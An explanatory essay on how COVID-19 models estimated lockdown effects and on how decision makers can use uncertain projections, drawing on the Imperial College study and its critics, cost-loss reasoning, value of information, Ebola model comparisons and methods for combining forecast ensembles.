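In 2020 Seth Flaxman, Samir Bhatt and colleagues at Imperial College published a study in *Nature* of 11 European countries. They worked backwards from daily deaths up to 4 May to estimate R, and assumed that it depended on five government measures: encouraging social distancing, telling sick people to isolate, closing schools, banning public events and ordering a lockdown. Their equation has roughly this form:

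R = R0 × exp(−a₁I₁ − a₂I₂ − a₃I₃ − a₄I₄ − a₅I₅ − bL)

Each I changes from 0 to 1 when its measure begins, and each a sets the size of that measure's effect, which is the same in every country. L changes to 1 when a country introduces its last measure, and b varies that measure's effect by country.

They estimated that lockdown reduced transmission by 81% (95% range 75% to 87%), and that the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths. Both figures spread quickly. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state relied on the study in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

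In this equation, R can fall only when a government acts. If frightened people started staying at home a week before an order, the model attributes the resulting fall in R to one of the measures. The 3.1 million therefore includes lives saved by voluntary caution, and the comparison is with a Europe in which nobody reacted to the epidemic.

In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) re-ran the published code and focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Transmission also fell in Sweden, and the model attributed a 71% reduction there to the ban on public events, although it estimated an effect of less than 2% for the same ban in the other ten countries. The model could do this because the ban was Sweden's last measure and therefore had its own adjustable parameter, b.

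They suspected that the model attributed most of the effect to whichever measure came last. To test this, they changed the definitions of the Swedish measures. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and different versions of the Imperial model used different dates. Sweden also closed upper secondary schools and universities but not schools for younger children, which may or may not count as closing schools. Changing these definitions changed which measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to that measure.

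The effects of individual measures are hard to separate because governments introduced them close together, while deaths follow infections by several weeks and at very variable intervals. If two measures a week apart together reduce R from 3.5 to 0.7, a cut of 80%, the first may have done nothing and the second everything, or each may have cut transmission by 55%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. The two explanations imply different infections only in the week between the measures, and the variable delay before death blurs the difference. Statisticians call such separate effects "not identifiable". In the UK data, the lockdown and the ban on events began on the same day, so British deaths alone could never separate their effects.

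Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial had already said that they could not separate the effects of the other four measures. In their reply to Soltesz and colleagues, they accepted that no one could rank the measures from a single country's data, and that they could have been more explicit about the large adjustment for Sweden. But they maintained that lockdown stood out across all the countries together. The probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76% even in the simpler model that their critics preferred, which had no special adjustment for the last measure, and 100% in a version that let every measure's effect vary somewhat between countries.

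They also removed one country at a time. Removing Sweden markedly changed the simpler model's estimates but hardly changed the published model's. This stability offers limited reassurance, because the published model includes a separate adjustment for Sweden, so Sweden has little influence on the shared estimates even when it is included.

Their simulation is better evidence. They generated artificial epidemics using the real dates of the measures, in which one measure cut transmission by an average of 59% and the others by 5%. They also added an influence that the fitted model did not include, to represent spontaneous changes in behaviour. The model still recovered the right effects of the measures. However, they started the hidden influence at a random time. In March 2020 public fear and government orders rose together, and a model is most likely to attribute the effect of one to the other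 when they coincide. The researchers noted that recovering a strong effect when one exists does not rule out other explanations for the real data.

A credibility sheet on the IMAG wiki, a US government site for biomedical modellers, rated the sensitivity analysis of this family of models as "extensive". The developers had varied the assumed ranges of several inputs. The sheet rated testing against competing models as "insufficient / unknown".

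### Three models of the same deaths

Vincent Chin, who led the test of New York's death forecasts, also led such a comparison. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) fitted three models to the European deaths. The first was Flaxman's. The second, which Imperial had developed for the United States, let R vary with people's movements, as recorded by Google, and also drift somewhat from week to week. The third combined movement with the government measures.

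Flaxman's model and the movement model matched daily deaths about equally well to the eye, but they gave very different values of R at the time of lockdown:

| Country | Flaxman's model, day before lockdown | Flaxman's model, at lockdown | Movement model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| France | 4.06 | 0.71 | 1.69 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

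In Flaxman's model, lockdown ended an epidemic that was still growing fast. In the movement model, R was already below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. In the combined model, the ban on public events had a clear effect, but lockdown had one only when the data extended to July.

The preprint concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". Its argument for the movement model was that this model scored best on statistical measures that reward fit and penalise flexibility. But these scores measure how well a model describes deaths, and two models can do that equally well while implying different causes for the fall in deaths. The movement model's results were also unstable. When Chin and colleagues extended the data from May to July and added three countries, its estimate of Belgium's R at lockdown dropped from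 4.83 to 1.43, and the two 95% ranges did not overlap.

A lockdown can still be useful if R is already near or below 1. Suppose infections pass from one person to the next every five days. After 30 days, an R of 0.9 leaves new infections at 53% of their starting level, while an R of 0.7 leaves them at 12%. The combined model has a different weakness, because it accounts for movement separately. Lockdowns work largely by reducing movement, so the model's estimate for lockdowns leaves out much of their effect. Chin and colleagues themselves warned against drawing causal conclusions from it.

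The published version, *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021), dropped the claim of gross exaggeration and called the impact of lockdown "uncertain and highly model dependent". This wording fits the evidence much better, and it implies that the small estimate of lockdown's effect is as doubtful as the large one.

In January 2021 Flaxman raised a related objection to a different study, which had found no clear benefit from stay-at-home orders and business closures. In comments quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, he said that a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence of no effect, and that second and third lockdowns had by then made the effects plainly visible. Bhatt conceded that it was still very difficult to separate compulsory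 from voluntary measures without data on how far people complied. In Gelman's view, a lockdown has an effect only in comparison with some alternative.

Some of the disagreement comes from not stating that alternative. Brauner et al., in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, used data from 41 countries and found that stay-at-home orders had only a modest effect, smaller than that of closing schools and universities or of limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people. This can be consistent with Flaxman's 81%, because an order to stay at home adds less if schools, shops and restaurants have already closed. A whole package could cut transmission by 80% even if its last component contributed little.

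*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compares how well eight models with different structures, including Flaxman's, predict countries left out of the fitting. The models that allowed transmission to vary for unrecorded reasons, unlike Flaxman's, predicted better and gave steadier estimates. Across these more flexible models, the high ranking of school and university closures and the modest effect of stay-at-home orders were largely stable. This is encouraging, but all eight models could share a mistake. Sharma and colleagues caution that if an unrecorded influence coincides with a measure, the measure's estimated effect may include the effect of that influence.

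There is some evidence that this happened. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to US data and got quite different estimates of the effects. Methods without an explicit comparison group tended to give larger estimates, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. More recently, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimated the effect of whole sets of measures, which requires less of the data but does not rank the measures individually.

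The estimate of lives saved is even more sensitive to assumptions, because it also depends on how the epidemic would have ended. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, an article opposed to lockdowns, cites a model that let people differ in susceptibility and in how many others they met. This model lowered the estimate of deaths averted from 3.1 million to 132,400 and reportedly fit the recorded deaths better. Differences between people do make an uncontrolled epidemic smaller, but they would have to be very large to lower the estimate 23-fold. The heavy second wave also makes it hard to believe that Europe was so close to running out of susceptible people.

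### Reporting the range of credible conclusions

Economists had argued about the same problem decades earlier. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that researchers tried many versions of a statistical model and published the one they liked. Chin and colleagues accuse the Imperial team of something similar, because the team had the movement data and the movement model before the *Nature* paper appeared but reported only the other model in it.

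Leamer's remedy was to choose a set of alternative assumptions and report the full range of conclusions they produce. He considered a conclusion sturdy only if the set of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. In his example, some choices of explanatory variables indicated that executions deter murder, while others were consistent with executions increasing the number of murders.

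Leamer's method, extreme bounds analysis, reports the highest and lowest estimates from a family of models. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* objects that the method is arbitrary in a similar way to the selective reporting it was meant to replace. A researcher can narrow the interval by leaving out awkward models, or discredit a finding by including absurd ones. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke think Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the solution. They put more faith in better research designs, such as natural experiments, in which similar groups happen to receive different treatment. For lockdowns, this would mean comparing similar regions that acted at different times. This is good advice for later research, but a minister in March 2020 had no such comparison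 to use.

Charles Manski, another economist, starts with the weakest assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. Suppose the invented country has tested 200,000 of its ten million people with a perfectly accurate test, and 40,000 were positive. With no further assumptions, between 40,000 and 9.84 million people have been infected, because anywhere from none to all of the untested people could have been. If untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested ones, which is plausible when most people seek a test because they feel ill, the upper limit falls to two million. Any narrower range requires another assumption, such as a specific ratio of hidden to confirmed cases. Readers can see how much each assumption narrows the range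 and stop at the last one they accept.

Even a range as wide as 40,000 to two million is useful if it reflects how little is known, because it shows why a random survey would be worth paying for. A single estimate of 400,000 would hide that uncertainty.

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, also examines how people build and use models. In his method, sensitivity auditing, the auditor asks who commissioned the model and what they wanted from it, which assumptions are hidden in the code, whether the modellers narrowed the input ranges to make the output look precise, and whether the model addresses the right problem. An auditor of Flaxman's model would have closely examined the adjustment for each country's last measure. An auditor of Report 9 might have asked why it counted deaths and hospital beds but not lost schooling. However, an audit doesn't produce a number, and a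 hostile auditor can find a questionable assumption in any model. An audit is most useful when the auditor also changes the assumption and reports how the results change.

Researchers now routinely do more sensitivity testing. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, a study of Europe's second wave, repeated its estimates under 86 conditions. It also states that estimates highly sensitive to modelling assumptions should not guide policy.

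### Whether the preferred action changes

That rule is too strict, because a projection can change a great deal without changing what a government should do. In the two-input example, the death toll ranges from 5,000 to 45,000. Suppose the minister considers restrictions justified if more than 4,000 people would otherwise die. All four combinations of inputs give a toll above that threshold, so the minister would favour restrictions in every case. By the Sobol indices, learning the number of infections would remove 44% of the variance, but it would not affect the decision.

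Now suppose the restrictions do more harm, so the minister would impose them only to avoid more than 20,000 deaths. The model, the ranges and the Sobol indices are the same as before, but only the worst combination of the two inputs now justifies the restrictions. Finding that either input is low would be enough to rule them out. A minister should therefore ask the modellers at what value of an input the preferred action changes, and whether that value is credible. The minister should also ask whether using another credible model would change the preferred action.

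The lockdown dispute matters more for some decisions than for others. It matters little to a government choosing between reducing contacts and doing nothing, since Soltesz and colleagues call it indisputable that the measures helped to reduce the spread, and Chin and colleagues reject the reading that they were totally ineffective. But the choice of model could change the decision of a government that has already banned events and is considering a stay-at-home order. If the UK's R was 3.39 on the eve of lockdown, as in Flaxman's model, existing measures were failing badly and only a drastic cut in contacts would have stopped the epidemic. If R was close to 1.11, as in the movement model, a further cut of about 10% would have stopped the growth, and a milder measure might have achieved it.

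## When an inaccurate projection still helps a decision

Meteorologists faced this problem long before epidemiologists did, because a farmer can use even a poor weather forecast to save a harvest and may have no use for an accurate one. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways in which a forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what later happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision. Calibration and skill are measures of quality. If a modeller expects 31,000 deaths but publishes 88,000 to frighten people, the forecast lacks consistency.

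A higher-quality forecast is not necessarily more valuable. Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value may not rise with quality if the measure of quality is too simple.

Some philosophers of science judge models in a similar way. Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. The answer depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model represents the world. A very realistic simulation that takes a month to run is inadequate for a minister who must decide within a week. Parker's main example is a model of the Rhine delta that researchers built to screen and rank Dutch water policies up to 2100. They couldn't check its predictions for 2100, but they did check whether it correctly placed past lake levels above or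 below the point where serious damage begins, which matters more for choosing a policy than the exact level does.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

After a projection fails, its defenders can usually find some purpose for which it was adequate. Modellers can guard against this by naming the purpose beforehand. Parker also separates success in a single instance from reliable success in a type of use. A minister needs reliable success, since one good decision may have been luck.

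### The cost-loss rule

How much a forecast error matters depends on the price of the precaution. Suppose hospitals will run out of beds with probability p. The government can prepare at a cost C, which prevents all the harm. If it does not prepare and the shortage comes, the loss is L. Preparing costs C whatever happens, while not preparing costs pL on average, so the government should prepare if pL is greater than C, or

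p > C/L.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain this rule for users of weather forecasts. They note that the loss can include human suffering if someone is willing to quantify it.

Suppose preparing for a shortage costs the government 1 unit (C), and a shortage it has not prepared for costs it 10 (L). It should then prepare if the chance of a shortage is above C/L, or 10%. A modelling group puts the chance at 60%, but the true chance is 30%. The forecast is double the true chance, but the error does no harm because the government would prepare with either figure. Now suppose C is 5, which raises the threshold to 50%. The 60% forecast leads the government to prepare when it should not. It spends 5 to avoid an average loss of 3, so the error costs it 2 on average.

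A small error can do more harm than a large one. With C back at 1, a forecast of 12% when the true chance is 8% is off by only four percentage points but leads to the wrong choice. The mistake costs just 0.2 on average, because the government pays 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.8.

Few precautions against an epidemic prevent all the harm. If preparing prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes C/(eL). With C = 1, L = 10 and e = 0.25, the threshold is 40%, so the forecast of 60% and the true 30% again lead to different choices. A government considering a lockdown therefore needs both a forecast of the epidemic and an estimate of how well lockdowns work, and those estimates were at least as contested as the death tolls.

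Palmer and Richardson also measure the value of a forecasting system on a scale where 1 means that users decide as well as they would with perfect knowledge, and 0 means that they do no better than by relying on how often the event usually happens. They compared two rainfall forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in summer 2014. The centre's single high-resolution forecast had no value for users with a very high or very low ratio of C to L. Its ensemble forecast, which gives probabilities, had value for a much wider range of users. A user with a threshold of 5%, for example, needs to know about unlikely events that a single best guess leaves out.

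Epidemics fit this scheme less well than rain does. A new virus has no usual frequency, so the scale has no natural zero. Projections also often come without a probability. Report 9 assigned no probability to its projected 510,000 deaths, so a minister who wanted to use the rule would have had to supply one. Other decision rules work without agreed probabilities, but this one needs a value for p.

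### The value of information

The value of information is the improvement in the expected result of a decision that comes from learning something before making it. For perfect information, which removes all the uncertainty, it is

EVPI = minₐ Σⱼ pⱼCₐⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ minₐ Cₐⱼ.

Here Cₐⱼ is the cost of taking action a if possibility j is true, and pⱼ is the probability of j. The first term is the expected cost of the action that is best on average. The second is the expected cost if the decision maker first learns which possibility is true and then chooses the best action for it.

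In the example where C is 5 and the chance of a shortage is 30%, the government's best choice without further information is not to prepare, at an average cost of 3. If it could learn whether the shortage was coming, it would prepare only when necessary, at an average cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, 1.5. But if preparing cost 12, more than the loss from a shortage, the government would never prepare, so even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing to it.

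Real projections are imperfect. Suppose the government is about to commission one, and expects a 25% chance that the result will raise its estimate from 30% to 60% and a 75% chance that it will lower the estimate to 20%. If C is 1, the government will prepare in either case, so the projection has no value for this decision, however good the modelling. If C is 5, it will prepare only if the estimate rises to 60%. The projection then lowers its average cost from 3 to 2.75, so it is worth 0.25.

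A projection's value depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A very accurate forecast can still be no help with the choice at hand. Memon and colleagues point out that even when a model has a good forecasting record, modellers must assume how a new intervention would change transmission and behaviour, and that they often leave this assumption unstated.

### Ranking actions when the level is wrong

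A minister choosing between policies may need to know only which is best, and a model can identify the best policy even if its projected death toll is far off. The simplest case is an error that multiplies every result by the same factor. If the IFR in the invented country was a third of the assumed value, projected deaths fall from 88,000 to about 29,000 without restrictions and from 31,000 to about 10,000 with contacts halved, so halving contacts still leads to fewer deaths.

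However, the restrictions now prevent 19,000 deaths instead of 57,000. A minister who thinks they are worthwhile only if they prevent at least 30,000 deaths would now reject them. Ranking the options by deaths is therefore enough only when they cost about the same, or when the option with fewer deaths is also cheaper.

In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that the relative effectiveness of policies was insensitive to R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 and to an IFR between 0.25% and 1.0%. Their suppression results agree with this. For every R0 and every threshold for starting distancing, the package with all four measures had the fewest deaths of the three, and the package without closures had the most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the package with all four measures contains every measure in the other two. Only the comparison between those two, one with closures and the other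 with household quarantine, really tests whether the ranking depends on the assumptions.

Nor does the ranking reveal whether schools had to close at all. Report 9 put Britain's maximum intensive care capacity at about 5,000 beds, and projected the following peak demand:

| R0 | Isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | Isolation, general distancing and closures | All four measures |
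|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3,300–3,800 | 930–2,900 | 920–2,700 |
| 2.2 | 7,300–7,700 | 1,200–3,700 | 1,100–3,400 |
| 2.4 | 9,700–11,000 | 1,200–5,700 | 1,200–4,900 |
| 2.6 | 15,000–17,000 | 1,500–7,100 | 1,400–5,600 |

Hospitals could have coped with schools open at an R0 of 2.0 but not at 2.2. A government that wanted to close schools only if intensive care would otherwise overflow therefore needed to know R0 quite precisely, and the stable ranking would not have helped it.

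The three-month mitigation packages are even less stable. The package that prevented the most deaths was the same at an R0 of 2.2 as at 2.4. But for three of the four starting thresholds, the package that best limited peak demand for beds included school closures at 2.4 and not at 2.2. The claim of insensitivity also covers only the R0 values the team tried, which did not reach the 3.0 to 3.5 that later fitted British deaths best.

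### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

Published projections of the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak differed so widely that people questioned whether models were any use. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, re-ran 37 of the Ebola models, starting each with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without any intervention, the models projected between 184 and 9,887 cases.

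The researchers then simulated five measures in every model, each changing its target by 30%, and ranked the measures by the number of cases. Reducing transmission at funerals, where mourners could catch the virus from the body, came first in 22 models and in the top two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community came first in 10 models and in the top two in 33. Treating more patients in hospital never came first.

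They also calculated the value of information, treating all 37 models as equally likely. Learning which model was right would have reduced expected cases by 11%, and learning only which of four basic structures was right would have reduced them by 9%. Learning only whether the right model's projection was low or high would have reduced them by about 1%, although people had mostly argued about the size of the projections.

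When many models agree on a ranking because they share an assumption, their agreement adds little to what one of them would show. This seems to have happened here. Only 15 of the 37 models represented funerals as a separate source of infection. To simulate safer burials in the other 22, Li and colleagues had to assume what share of transmission happened at funerals, and they used an average from the eight models that represented both funerals and hospitals. By their counts, 21 of the 22 models that relied on this average put funeral measures first, while only one of the other 15 did. Of the eight models that supplied the average, six put community transmission first.

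Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choices for the simpler models "may hamper fair comparisons". Their finding that the two leading measures usually beat the hospital measures is better supported than their ranking of the leading two. Pandemic models can produce the same wrong result, that an order is very effective, if they all leave out voluntary caution.

Another common assumption, the equal 30% effect, is doubtful because some measures are harder to carry out than others. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) dropped it. The study used the same 37 models but grouped the measures into three sets and tried 27 combinations of assumptions about how much effect each set would have for a given amount of spending. When the sets were equally effective, community measures now generally led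 to the fewest cases. Funeral measures did better if they achieved a 40% reduction and community measures only 20%. With a small budget, whichever measure was cheap tended to do best.

In this second study, perfect information would have reduced expected cases by 19% with a small budget and by 57% with a large one. The researchers conclude that information is worth more when budgets are large, but the absolute reduction is nearly the same, at 343 cases with the small budget and 356 with the large one. The percentage rises because a larger budget leaves fewer cases to prevent. The kind of information worth having does change with the budget. With a small budget, learning how cost relates to effectiveness would have reduced cases by 11%, and learning which epidemic model was right would have reduced them by 10%. With a large budget, the figures were 5% and 53%.

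### New York's hospital beds

Preparing for an epidemic usually means choosing an amount, such as a number of beds. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, describe how the cost-loss rule extends to this case. Let C be the cost of preparing one bed and L the harm to a patient who needs a bed and has none. Another bed is worth preparing if the chance that a patient will need it is greater than C/L. The planner should therefore stop adding beds when that chance falls to C/L. If C/L is one tenth, beds should run short one time in ten, and some should stand empty the other nine times. Good planning therefore usually leaves some beds empty, and this does not show that the forecast was bad.

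In spring 2020 New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, relied on projections that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units with ventilators. According to press reports that Ioannidis and colleagues collected, 18,569 patients were in hospital on about 10 April and 4,908 were in intensive care, a number that had just fallen for the first time. The projections were seven to eight times too high, and in May Cuomo said the models "were all wrong."

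Suppose the state had been forced to choose between preparing 140,000 beds and preparing 10,000. The larger number would have meant paying for 130,000 more beds, and the smaller would have left 8,569 patients without one. Even in hindsight, the larger number would have been better if leaving a patient without a bed was more than about 15 times as bad as the cost of preparing one. For a choice between 40,000 and 2,500 intensive care units, the ratio is about 16. That is easy to defend because most patients who need a ventilator and do not get one will die, while Report 9 assumed that half of those in critical care would survive. The case is weaker for ordinary beds, since some of those patients could have managed at home with oxygen.

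New York was not limited to those two numbers, and 20,000 beds would have been enough at a seventh of the cost of 140,000. Cuomo lacked a probability for each level of demand. If demand had a 10% chance of exceeding 60,000 beds and a 1% chance of exceeding 140,000, a planner who considered a missing bed 10 times as bad as the cost of preparing one should have prepared 60,000, and only one who considered it 100 times as bad should have prepared 140,000. "Up to 140,000" is consistent with those probabilities, but also with 140,000 being the likely outcome.

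Preparing too little was dangerous because infections in the state had reportedly been doubling nearly every three days. At that pace, the number of patients would have grown from 18,569 to more than 140,000 in nine days, and few hospitals can find staff and ventilators that quickly.

Over-preparing probably did more harm by disrupting hospitals' ordinary work than through the extra beds themselves. Ioannidis and colleagues write that most hospitals kept largely empty wards, that patients with heart attacks stayed away and that important treatments, such as those for cancer, were delayed. Hospitals in Tennessee expected to lose $3.5 billion in revenue by the end of June because of limits on surgery and a sharp fall in patient numbers. Bed projections can explain only part of these serious harms, because some patients avoided hospitals for fear of catching the virus there and would have done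 so whatever the models projected. If inflated projections contributed to New York's discharge of COVID-19 patients into nursing homes, over-preparing may also have caused deaths directly.

Tennessee is a clearer case than New York of an error that could have changed the right choice. In early April a model projected that the state would need about 15,500 inpatient beds. Within days the projection fell to 1,232, well below existing capacity. A hospital that postponed operations because of the first figure might have gone ahead with them under the second.

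Each precaution therefore needs its own probability threshold. Ordering ventilators is fairly cheap and takes time, so it makes sense even when the probability of needing them is low. Postponing cancer treatment does far more harm, and hospitals can delay that decision until beds start to fill. A state that bases both decisions on the same worst-case figure ignores this difference in harm.

### Dividing scarce supplies

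Another state might have needed a ventilator that sat unused in New York. When supplies are limited, the government has to decide where to send them, so it needs to know how need compares from place to place. Gerding and colleagues built a score for forecasts around this decision.

Suppose the government has K ventilators to divide among several places. If it wants to minimise the expected number of patients who go without, it should divide them so that every place has the same forecast chance of running short. The score then compares the result with what a planner who knew the future could have achieved:

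score = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K),

where xᵢ is the number that place i receives and yᵢ is the number it turns out to need. The first term counts the patients who go without, and the second removes those whom no division could have helped. A score of zero is perfect.

In an example from the paper, the forecast gives an average need of 1 in one place and 4 in another, with the same shape of uncertainty in each. The best way to divide 10 units is then 2 and 8. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10, so two patients in the second place go without. Perfect foresight would still have left one patient without, so the score is 1. Doubling the forecast to averages of 2 and 8 changes neither the best split nor the score, because the decision depends only on the ratio between the two places' forecasts.

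Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to real forecasts of US hospital admissions during the Omicron wave, imagining that the government had supplies for 15,000 patients. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, CU-select had the best allocation score of the ten models, even though its forecasts were too low and it ranked fourth on the WIS. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS but the third-worst allocation score. Following its forecasts would have sent too many supplies to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California.

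Over 13 weeks the two rankings were more alike, with the same four models at the top of each. The Forecast Hub's ensemble did best, with an average of 389 avoidable cases of unmet need. Allocating supplies by population, without a forecast, came second with 464 and beat every individual model.

A model can do well on the WIS and badly here because the WIS amounts to an average over many imaginary buyers with different cost-loss ratios. A model with a good average may still do poorly on the one decision that somebody faces. By contrast, the allocation score suits only one kind of decision, and the supply of 15,000 was hypothetical. It also assumes that the supplies do not change how many people fall ill, which is reasonable for hospital beds but not for vaccines or lockdowns.

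### Outcomes the model leaves out

A minister deciding whether to close schools needed more than a forecast of COVID-19 deaths, even a perfect one. Ioannidis and colleagues object that almost all the influential models covered only COVID-19 outcomes, often just deaths or hospital needs, while the decisions also affected other illnesses and the economy. They want models that combine several outcomes and count years of healthy life lost instead of deaths, because the median age of those who had died by June 2020 was about 80.

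Report 9 is open to this objection. Ferguson and colleagues stated that they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, and warned that suppression would have enormous social and economic costs, but they still concluded that it was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Their model supports the narrower claim that, on its assumptions, hospitals would have been overwhelmed under mitigation. Whether that made suppression the right choice also depended on lost schooling and income, which the model left out. A minister who simply picked the suppression package with the fewest deaths would always have picked the one with the most restrictions.

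An epidemic model helps to estimate p and L in the cost-loss rule, but the minister has to get C from somewhere else. When nobody can estimate C well, the minister can still use p and L to calculate how large C would have to be to change the decision.

In the invented country, the government's order prevented 33,000 deaths beyond those that voluntary caution prevented. If each of those people would have lived ten more years, the order saved 330,000 years of life, or about 12 days for each of the ten million inhabitants. The order was then worthwhile if its other effects took less than 12 days of healthy life from the average person. If the restrictions lasted six months, that limit equals a fall of about 7% in everyone's quality of life during that time. Critics and defenders of the order can argue about whether the real fall was larger. The answer also depends on the model, since the ministers'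 exaggerated figure of 57,000 lives saved would have raised the limit from 12 days to 21. If the people saved had only five years left to live, both limits would halve.

Including every outcome in one model, as Ioannidis and colleagues propose, would make such comparisons explicit. It would also add forecasts of unemployment and lost learning that may be no more reliable than the forecasts of deaths, and somebody would have to decide how many lost school days equal a year of life. That decision is political, and the public can challenge it more easily if the modellers report each outcome separately before combining them.

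C also needs a counterfactual, because it should include only the additional harm that an order causes. An uncontrolled epidemic also empties restaurants, closes schools when teachers fall ill and keeps heart patients away from hospitals. A critic who blames the lockdown for the whole recession ignores what would have happened without it, as does a minister who credits it with every life saved since March.

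## Deciding when models disagree

On 3 June 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub website showed eight models' forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths in a single week about three weeks later. Ioannidis and colleagues pointed out that the central forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190 deaths, and that the 95% intervals together stretched from fewer than 100 to more than 16,000. An official who planned for the highest central forecast would have prepared for more than four times as many deaths as one who planned for the lowest, even though deaths are easier to forecast than cases.

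Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* warns that leaders may settle on the one model that supports what they already want to do. Combining the models avoids this, and ensembles have usually been more reliable than the individual models in them. But modellers commonly combine forecasts in two ways, and the choice between them can change a decision.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

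*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods using two bell curves. Suppose these are forecasts of how many beds a hospital will need. Model A's forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and model B's has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

To average probabilities, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did, the modeller picks a number of beds, asks each model how likely demand is to stay at or below it, and averages the answers. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool. To average quantiles, the modeller picks a probability, asks each model which number of beds would be enough with that probability, and averages the numbers. For a probability of 90%, model A gives about 113 beds and model B about 126, so the average is just under 120. With equal weights, the two methods are

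F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x) and Q(θ) = ½Q₁(θ) + ½Q₂(θ),

where F(x) is the probability that demand is at most x, and Q(θ) is the number of beds that is enough with probability θ.

| | Model A | Model B | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Chance of needing 105 to 115 beds | 24% | 16% | 20% | 50% |
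| Chance of needing more than 125 beds | 0.6% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

Averaging probabilities gives a curve with two humps, one near each model's mean, which shows that the models disagree. Averaging quantiles gives a curve with a single hump at 110 and assigns a 50% chance to a range that is unlikely under both models. If the hospital has 125 beds and should prepare more whenever the chance of a shortage is above 5%, it would prepare more after averaging probabilities but not after averaging quantiles.

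The variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, here 62.5 + 100. The second term measures how much the models disagree. Averaging their quantiles instead leaves out this term, so moving model B's mean to 1,000 without changing its standard deviation would not widen the combined forecast.

Howerton and colleagues argue that the way to average models should depend on why they differ. Averaging quantiles makes sense if each model is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, because the noise cancels, while averaging probabilities makes sense if the models represent rival hypotheses, only one of which may be true. They tested this with four simulated models of an outbreak among 1,000 people, two with lasting immunity and two in which it faded. When immunity fades, the outbreak either dies out after 500 to 1,000 infections or persists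 and reaches 1,500 to 2,000 within a year. Averaging quantiles produced a peak between 1,000 and 1,500 infections, where none of the models had one, and averaging probabilities scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

For the height of the first peak, where fading immunity hardly matters, averaging quantiles did better 54% of the time. This rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. But the simulated outcomes always came from the same family of models, and a real epidemic might not behave like any of them.

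Results with real forecasts are mixed, and Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, find no consensus on the best way to combine them. Simple probability averages tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For COVID-19 projections months ahead, the Scenario Modeling Hub's trimmed probability average did best. Neither method corrects a mistake shared by every model, such as leaving out voluntary caution.

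### Finding out why the models disagree

Some disagreement comes from modellers answering different questions, and averaging their projections cannot fix that. Shea, Runge and colleagues (2020) propose a process for finding such misunderstandings in *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management*. A decision maker, such as a public health agency, first states the objective and the policies under consideration. Each modelling group then independently projects the results of every policy. The decision maker shares the projections without naming the groups, and the groups discuss why they differ. Each group then revises its own projections independently, without having to reach agreement with the others, and the decision maker combines the revised projections.

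The independent first round is meant to stop everyone from adopting the first idea or deferring to the most famous professor. If time is short, the agency can base an interim decision on that round.

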